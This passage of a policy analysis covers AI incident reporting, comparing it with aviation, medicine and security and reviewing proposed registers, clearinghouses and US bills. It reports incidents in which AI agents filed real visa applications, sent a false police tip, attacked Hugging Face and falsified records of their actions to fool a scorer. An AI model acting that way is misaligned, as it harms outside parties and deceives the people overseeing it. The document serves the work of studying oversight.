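A month later, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models. Hoefer describes one model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

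Anthropic's public report did not name the systems involved. A State Department official revealed that the model had filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic took roughly two months to find the tip and tell the police, who criticised the delay.

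All of this happened before Anthropic announced on 9 September that its wider search had found nothing new. Perhaps Anthropic searched only for break-ins, which would have excluded a model that filled in a public form. If so, the definition of an incident determined what Anthropic found as well as what it reported.

The recipients couldn't easily have raised the alarm either. The State Department had held the first application since May and the police had held the tip since July, presumably without knowing that an AI model had sent them. The electricity firm's engineers in the nonsense-string example are in the same position, because they can see the damage but not what caused it. The developer has records of what the model did, but can't always tell from them whether the system at the other end was real.

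In the Medicare case, the Australian government heard about a June event only in September. The dates alone don't show whether a similar problem caused the delay. OpenAI may have taken months to notice the event, or it may have noticed early and waited to tell the government.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach under state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. According to a passage in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content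 the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the hacking tests.

The remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, applies only if three conditions are all met, and people could reasonably disagree about each one.

**The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some falsified output. This strengthens the case for reporting. But the falsified entries were small, easily spotted tests, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to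 fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

**It must happen outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour.** The attack took place during a test, but ExploitGym measures hacking ability within a closed environment and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think this condition is arguably met.

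**It must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach did limited damage, far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and its technical report describes the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape. A regulator that wanted a report could cite both statements to argue that the incident meets this condition.

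A legal duty to report would probably not have made the news travel faster in this case. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day, well within California's usual 15 days. Its public account was far more detailed than the date and short summary that the state laws require. The duty would matter more for a company that preferred to stay silent, but such a company could cite uncertainty about any of the three conditions as a reason not to report.

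The deadline is also a problem because a developer could honestly decide that an incident was not reportable and discover three weeks later that it was. Fifteen days from 20 July is 4 August, but the analysis of whether the agents had falsified their records did not come out until 26 August. OpenAI had the transcripts much earlier, but there were more than a thousand, all very long. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose requiring a short first notice whenever a system behaves surprisingly or its safeguards fail, with the details to follow once the company has investigated.

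## Evidence from aviation, medicine and computer security

Aviation, medicine and computer security have had decades to work out which reports to combine and which to keep separate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews these fields in the United States, along with nuclear power, pesticides, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

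Researchers found that most reporting systems either help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them. Few do both, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Some fields therefore run several systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

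Extra channels can add information if someone combines them. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA receives reports of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting systems, so their review can't show how often such systems fail. They also didn't weigh the drawbacks of reporting against the benefits.

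### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United's pilots heard about it, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

The FAA wanted to collect such reports but knew that pilots might not trust the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. So it asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened in April 1976.

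Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports it:

1. She sends NASA a form with her name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on with her name still attached. Crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).
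3. Otherwise, NASA may contact her for more details. It then stamps the strip, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or other people in the report. If the hazard is urgent, it then alerts the FAA and others who need to know.

The FAA may still learn about the climb from another source, such as radar, and find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove she sent the report within ten days. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show she is unfit to fly.

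Accidents follow a different route, with different rules:

| | NASA's reporting system | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any hazard or mistake that someone chooses to report | All civil aviation accidents and serious incidents |
| Identities | NASA removes them | The report identifies the flights and organisations |
| Checking | NASA doesn't verify reports | Investigators establish the facts and the probable cause |
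| Output | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | A public report with recommendations |
| Penalties | The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone | The NTSB has no power to regulate or punish |

Aviation provides the best argument for keeping two channels with different rules, because a pilot can use the confidential channel to admit a mistake that nobody else noticed but can't use it to hide a crash.

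NASA's system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions during critical parts of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

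Collecting reports is also easier than using them. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days. They fully processed only 20% of the reports, a step that included adding them to the public database.

The American rail regulator copied the model and also asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and Wei and Heim report that some of them withdrew because they thought the program was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator weren't enough to persuade most railroads to take part.

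### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that the investigators' analysis showed several reporting systems had held signs of the danger for years (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

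| Measure of close calls near the airport | Period | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, in one voluntary programme | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 |
| Cockpit alarms telling pilots how to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
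| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

Each source counted something different, so these figures don't contradict one another. But without a standard definition of "too close", analysts struggled to compare airports or track the risk over time.

Access to the data was also uneven. The airline saw its pilots' reports and some alarm data, but not the measurements of how close aircraft had come to each other. The Army didn't take part in the main data-sharing programme. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

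However, the FAA's air traffic organisation had access to many of these sources and still missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 possible safety problems around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as near collisions. NTSB staff said the FAA had mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. They also said managers had often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad.

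The NTSB blamed the collision on several failures, starting with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists as contributing factors the lack of effective data sharing and the FAA's failure to act on earlier NTSB recommendations, including one for equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. Better sharing might have helped the Army and the airline, but the FAA mainly needed to analyse and act on the information it already had.

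The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such events. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in an event while the data are still available.

### Pooling reports about medicines

Medical trials are too small to reveal very rare side effects, and they often exclude vulnerable patients. Most countries therefore collect reports of suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. National authorities send these reports to VigiBase, a World Health Organization database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden. It held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025). The reports use shared dictionaries of medicines and symptoms, so analysts can search for the same reaction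 across countries.

Analysts look for signals, which are signs that a medicine may be causing a reaction. Suppose 2% of all reports in a database mention liver damage. If 500 reports concern a new drug, about 10 should mention it. If 40 do, experts read those reports to see, for example, whether the damage began after the first dose and whether another illness could explain it. Analysts can make this comparison without knowing how many people take the drug, but it can't show how common the reaction is.

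Pooling reports can reveal problems that a single country would miss, as the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database* points out. But it also brings in duplicates. A doctor and a patient may report the same case, or an authority may fail to link a follow-up to the original report. Companies and authorities in several countries may read about the same patient in a medical journal and each file a report.

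Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala centre developed software to find these duplicates. It compares the patients' age and sex, the dates, the medicines and the reactions. A match on a rare drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol, because two unrelated patients are less likely to have both taken the rare drug.

When the software flagged a pair of vaccine reports as duplicates, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for other medicines. Automatically deleting one report from every flagged pair of reports on other medicines would therefore remove many reports of separate cases. The software found 80% to 85% of known vaccine duplicates and between 40% and 86% of the others, depending on the test set.

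Privacy makes the problem harder. VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials, which an earlier version of the software used, and some countries' data-sharing rules leave their reports with very little detail.

Under-reporting can also distort the data when some reactions are more likely to be reported than others. If doctors reported half of every kind of reaction to every drug, the share of each drug's reports that mention liver damage would be the same as with full reporting. But if a news story made doctors more likely to report liver damage from one drug, that drug would look more dangerous even if its risk had not changed. Reports of harm may also go to the wrong organisation. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

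The US Food and Drug Administration is also merging some of its channels. In March 2026 it launched a unified system that will absorb its database of drug reactions, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). It is too early to know whether the merger will reveal problems sooner.

### A pattern that no single firm can see

Pooling is most useful when each organisation sees only a few cases. Suppose five AI firms each expect one fault of a certain kind per month, and in one month each sees two.

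If faults occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the chance of seeing exactly *k* faults is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!. A firm that expects one fault has a 37% chance of seeing none, a 37% chance of seeing one and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. None of the five firms therefore has much reason to worry.

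Together, the firms expected five faults and saw ten. The chance of seeing at least ten is only about 3%, which would justify an investigation. Duplicates and under-reporting could both change the result:

| Reports considered | Expected | Seen | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| All five firms' | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| All five firms', after removing three duplicates | 5 | 7 | 24% |
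| All five firms', if they normally report half of their faults | 2.5 | 5 | 11% |

A 3% chance isn't proof of a problem. If the firms tracked 100 kinds of fault, each with an expected count of five, about three would look this unusual by chance in a typical month. The calculation would also be misleading if one user posted a trick online and hundreds copied it, because the faults would no longer be independent.

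Besides reporting their faults, the firms have to tell the analyst how many each would normally expect, which depends on how much people use its models. All five must also define the fault in the same way.

### Shared names for software flaws

In computer security, one flaw often affects products from several companies, as the nonsense string does. A researcher who finds such a flaw can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which privately warns the companies so they can prepare fixes. By default, CERT/CC publishes the flaw 45 days after first contacting them, even if some haven't finished their fixes. This process, called coordinated disclosure, gives companies time to fix a flaw and a deadline that discourages them from ignoring it.

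The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, software that many other products contain. A hospital could search all its suppliers' notices for that number to find those describing the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations can assign CVE numbers under common rules, so the programme links reports from many channels without requiring them all to go to one place. It also reduces the problem of duplicate reports, which VigiBase has to deal with after the reports arrive.

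However, the programme depended on a single funder. On 15 April 2025, MITRE, the American non-profit that runs it, warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute.

The scare encouraged alternatives. Some of the programme's board members announced a foundation to make the programme less dependent on one government. A computer security centre in Luxembourg launched a numbering system without a central authority, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025. That database gives flaws its own numbers but also lists their CVE numbers. Parallel databases provide a backup if one loses its funding, but without such cross-references, users could mistake one flaw for two.

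### Overlapping duties to report cyberattacks

Reporting of actual cyberattacks is much less unified. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies, as Wei and Heim note. Some overlap. For instance, a listed bank may have to tell its banking regulator about an attack within 36 hours and also disclose it to investors under securities rules. Anyone combining the reports would have to work out which ones described the same attack.

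The department recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms. Congress had already ordered CISA in 2022 to write a reporting rule for critical industries. CISA's 2024 draft would require companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Companies could skip the report if they had given substantially the same information to another agency that had an agreement with CISA. But CISA postponed the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026, so the main attempt to reduce the overlap was still a draft more than two years after the count.

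Compulsory reporting can be useful even when it is fragmented. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state laws which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. The requirement may have made companies more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that removed this exemption, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

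### How AI differs from these fields

AI has some of the features that make reporting work in the other fields, but it lacks others:

| | Aviation | Medicines | Computer security | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people can count | Flights | Doses or patients | Copies of a product | Conversations or tasks, though developers publish few figures |
| What a report describes | An accident or hazard on a flight | A suspected reaction in a patient | A flaw in named versions of a product | An event or flaw that laws and databases define differently |
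| How people find the cause | Wreckage, recordings and interviews | Patterns across many patients, then expert review | Reproducing the flaw | Transcripts and repeated tests, which may give different results |
| Who can investigate | The NTSB, by law | Medicines regulators | Mostly companies and researchers | In the US, mostly developers and the outsiders they admit |

In aviation, NASA acts as a neutral organisation that can collect reports of mistakes people would hide from a regulator. But it can offer pilots protection because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and may worry more about losing their jobs or being sued. Removing names from reports would also protect them less, because there are only a few frontier developers and the details could reveal which one was involved.

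Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines do, because competition already makes developers reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other programmes rely on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The US also has no AI equivalent of the NTSB. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, whereas an airline can't set such limits on an accident investigation.

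As with medicines, testing AI models before release can't reveal every rare harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a reporting system for AI similar to the one for medicines, and noted that existing regulators could act on some of the reports without new powers. Analysts could also borrow the method used to find signals in drug reports. If self-harm appeared in 2% of all chatbot reports but 8% of reports about one model, that model would deserve a closer look. But a drug's ingredients usually stay the same for years, while an AI model can change under the same name, so these reports, like test results, would need to give the exact version.

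Computer security is the closest match for flaws such as the nonsense string, because one warning can help several companies. Its system for numbering flaws would be harder to copy. A jailbreak may work once in ten attempts, or need rewording to work on a particular model, so people would need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. AI flaws may also be harder to fix completely. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every customer at once, while a software company often has to wait for customers to install an update. Developers of open models lack this advantage because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

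## Ways to join the channels

Aviation, medicine and computer security use common forms, neutral bodies and shared ID numbers to connect reports from different sources. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed similar links for AI, and a few early versions exist. Some proposals would leave reports where they are and make them easier to match, while others would send them all to one organisation. Centralising reports has its own risks.

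### Common records

When people describe the same event in different words, their reports are hard to match. Suppose five companies find attackers using the same nonsense string. One records a "jailbreak", another an "adversarial input" and a third "misuse by a customer". If all five used a common form, they would give the model version, date, method and harm under the same headings, and a shared number for the flaw would link their reports.

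Common records mainly make reports easier to compare. They also help analysts remove duplicates, but they can't make a company share a report it prefers to withhold.

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, though no country has to adopt it. In the same year, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws, in which the finder names the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and estimates how severe and how common it is. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues also proposed STREAM in 2025, which lists what developers should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations so that outsiders can judge the results.

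Companies are also writing reporting formats. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) and disclosed six more incidents. A company's format can make its own reports consistent over time, but readers would still struggle to compare companies if every developer had a different one.

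The main objection is that a reporting form covers only what its designers anticipated, and few would have anticipated a model applying for visas. The usual answer is to keep the compulsory part short and leave space for a free description. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency change what companies must report, because an event that is surprising this year may be well understood next year.

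### A public register of tests

The nearest AI equivalent of a consolidated tape would be a public list of tests. Each entry would state that a test took place, who ran it and on which version of the model. The tester could delay or withhold a sensitive result. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Tester | A government institute |
| Model | Third test version of a named model |
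| Conditions | Safeguards off, 100 million tokens per run |
| Subject | Ability to attack computer networks |
| Registered | 27 February |
| Test dates | 1 to 19 March |
| Result | Withheld while the developer makes repairs; next review on 1 September |

The register would let readers see which tests a report leaves out. If it lists five tests of a model and the system card describes three, a customer can ask about the other two. Registering a test before it starts also makes it harder to drop the test if it goes badly.

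A register that lists AI tests without their results shows how much testing was done but not what it found. It is closer to a private trading venue that reports only its total volume than to a market tape, which shows the price of every trade.

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this register for frontier AI. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would make developers publish information about their most capable models and submit to review by independent organisations. The groups that asked the White House to publish its testing framework were asking for the testing rules, which would not show which models officials had tested. Medicine offers a precedent. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register most drug trials publicly, but it lets them delay reporting some results while a product awaits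 approval.

Developers could object that an entry would reveal an unreleased product to rivals. The register could keep the entry sealed until the model's release, then publish it with its original filing date. Entries for models that are never released could become public after a fixed period, since companies also use unreleased models internally.

Deciding what counts as a test is harder. Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006 test runs, and a list of that length would be useless to most readers. The register could cover only outside tests and those a developer relies on when it decides to release a model. But a developer could then try a test informally and register it only if the model did well. An auditor with access to the developer's computer records could look for these informal runs.

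Because a register could also discourage voluntary testing, as disclosure theory suggests, it would work best alongside a duty to carry out certain tests.

### Clearinghouses for flaws

A clearinghouse is an independent body that receives reports, assesses them by one standard and passes them to everyone affected. Someone who found the nonsense string would report it once. The clearinghouse would check that the string works, find out which models it affects and warn all five companies on the same day. It would publish a description after the companies had time to fix the problem.

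Suppose the finder tells one company, and the other four each take 30 days to discover the string themselves and two more days to repair their models. Attackers could use it against those four for a total of 128 company-days (4 × 32). If a clearinghouse warned all four on the first day, the total would be eight company-days (4 × 2). A clearinghouse therefore warns companies sooner, as well as warning more of them, provided it can confirm the flaw quickly.

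In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an early attempt to join the channels. The open-source tool sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the centre that already coordinates repairs to ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool but note that it depends on developers choosing to respond.

One proposal is for a body that would accept jailbreak reports all year, check submitters' identities and grade each jailbreak on a scale written with input from all frontier developers. It would warn affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help companies share fixes. Participating developers would pay the people who find jailbreaks, who could publish their work and take credit for it after an agreed period of secrecy. The body would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how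 severe they were and how long the fixes took.

Those statistics need a common scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that a flaw one developer puts in its top category may barely interest another. Anthropic has published a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, which it wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their own criteria and let independent experts hear appeals. If a company overruled an expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and count it in published figures.

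Researchers also need legal protection. Those who try to make a model produce harmful answers usually break the developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme. Longpre and his co-authors therefore want developers to extend the promise to AI flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep confidentiality agreements for harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers.

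Two existing efforts overlap with these plans. President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to help coordinate work on vulnerabilities and repair them, according to Covington's *Eight key considerations for lawyers addressing cyber risks* (2026). Judging by its name, it will deal with weaknesses in computer systems and may not handle jailbreaks that get weapons advice from a model. The Frontier Model Forum already passes warnings among its six members. It is working to admit other developers and exploring how to share information with governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much its members use this exchange, which would not require it to reveal any flaws.

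Critics could object that a clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks. If a jailbreak produces biological weapons instructions, the clearinghouse could keep its details secret permanently, rather than for CERT/CC's usual 45 days, and still publish the date of the report, the flaw's severity and the time taken to fix it. If developers fund the clearinghouse, they could threaten to leave when it grades a flaw more harshly than they would like. Long-term contributions that don't depend on the grades would weaken that threat.

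### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks the company's claims and procedures. For instance, an auditor might check whether staff investigate alerts from a monitoring system. Audits make the company's public statements easier to verify, because someone outside the company can compare them with its private records.

An auditor's chance of catching a false claim depends heavily on who chooses those records. Suppose a company says that it investigated all 1,000 of last year's alerts but it actually ignored 50. An auditor who picks 60 alerts at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the ignored alerts. If the company picks the 60, the chance may be zero because the company can leave out the alerts it ignored.

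*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for longer than a normal test allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi called the evaluators that OpenAI let in that November "somewhat embedded", which fits the limits on Transluce's access.

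The audits closest to starting come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document calls for internal controls to monitor models and an internal team to check that the controls work. It also calls for an external auditor and review by a board committee.

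The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, Reuters reported, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company adopts the standards it will be audited against. If each company writes its own standards, clean audits at different companies will not mean the same thing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is working with the signatories on common standards, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

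The public may never see the audit findings. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Scott Kupor, a senior official working on AI policy, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would inform directors and perhaps officials, but a hospital choosing between two models would learn only what the companies decided to tell it.

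An auditor who depends on a company for fees or access has a reason to go easy on it, so a regulator could assign auditors or pay them from a common fund. Even without such a change, companies could publish a short statement of what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show and whether the auditor found serious problems, none of which would help anyone attack a model.

After an incident, a public investigator could replace one chosen by the company. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies. In the House, the ROOT CAUSE Act would place an investigations board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, that board could not regulate anyone,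 and its findings could not be used to impose civil or criminal liability. Aviation separates investigation from punishment in a similar way. The House board would investigate only if a majority of its members voted to, which could keep it away from politically awkward cases.

### One government intake for incidents

If the government had a single intake for incident reports, a company would report each incident once, and officials would pass the report to every agency that needs it. Agencies would see more of the incidents and could spot patterns across companies. An intake can't directly help developers detect incidents sooner, and slow detection caused the longest measurable delays in 2026. But officials could use one company's report to warn the others, which could prompt them to search their own records, as OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to do.

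The United States began to build such a system after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced five days earlier, demanded that AI companies report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty and said it was not optional, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. But the demand set out no penalties and, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, no way to monitor compliance, so it was closer to a warning than to a reporting law.

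Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that runs until 12 February 2027. Clayton chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building the reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but two days later Clayton said it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026).

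Michael told a meeting on 12 November about progress on national reporting standards. Reuters' account of the December meeting gives dates for audits and internal controls but not for the reporting system.

It is also unclear whether the system would replace existing routes. The October guidance already directs reports to CISA, CAISSI and the NSA. Hoefer notes that the task force is looking at a broader range of events than the guidance covers. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was not part of the task force when it began. Unless Michael's system forwards reports to these agencies, companies will have one more recipient to notify.

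### Who would the liability relief protect?

Companies may hesitate to report because a candid account shows what went wrong and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that such an account would be as useful to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors as to people trying to prevent the next incident.

The task force discussed legal relief in November, but news reports disagree about who would benefit. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Reuters reported, in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, that officials wanted to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward. Geller reported in *White House task force says companies deserve liability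 relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force had asked regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

Reuters and Geller describe relief for victims, and Geller quotes the task force's reasoning, which concerns organisations that recently had reasonable protections. The relief therefore probably covers the electricity firm in the nonsense-string example, and it might cover a developer that is hacked. There is much less reason to think it covers a developer whose agent attacks someone else. A request to regulators would not by itself stop private lawsuits.

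A narrower protection could encourage reports without excusing the underlying conduct. The government could promise not to use a report as evidence, as in NASA's system for pilots, while remaining free to act on facts it learned elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies could combine and anonymise some reports, though anonymity offers less protection when there are so few frontier developers.

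### What the bills in Congress would change

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the intake a legal basis. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

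The bill is broader than California's law. Companies would have to report theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report any attempt by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. California's law covers such attempts only if they cause serious harm or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies could send a first report and add details later, which addresses the objection that a short deadline forces them to guess at causes. The Commerce Department could share the reports with intelligence agencies and the police.

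The bill might have changed what happened in July. OpenAI staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. If the company had treated this as an attempt to evade oversight, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. Commerce could have warned others in time only if OpenAI had reported well before the deadline. The bill would probably have helped Anthropic more, which didn't start its own search until 23 July.

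Other bills would send information to other parts of the government:

- S. 5601 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to tell it within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk. Its definition of a large supplier includes at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).
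- The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review covered models before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, though they could release a model if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
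- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and faults to the government, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports.

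If Congress passed all of these bills without coordinating them, reporting could become more fragmented. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model made by a large Pentagon supplier. The developer might have to notify the Pentagon within three days and Commerce within seven, while California would not require a report until someone was injured. The bills would still be better than no reporting, and Congress could avoid much of the duplication by letting one report satisfy several duties.

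### Accepting one another's reports

California's SB 53 already lets the state designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A company can then meet its state duty by following the federal rule, even if it sends California no report. This saves companies work, but California would need a separate arrangement to see what they reported to the federal government.

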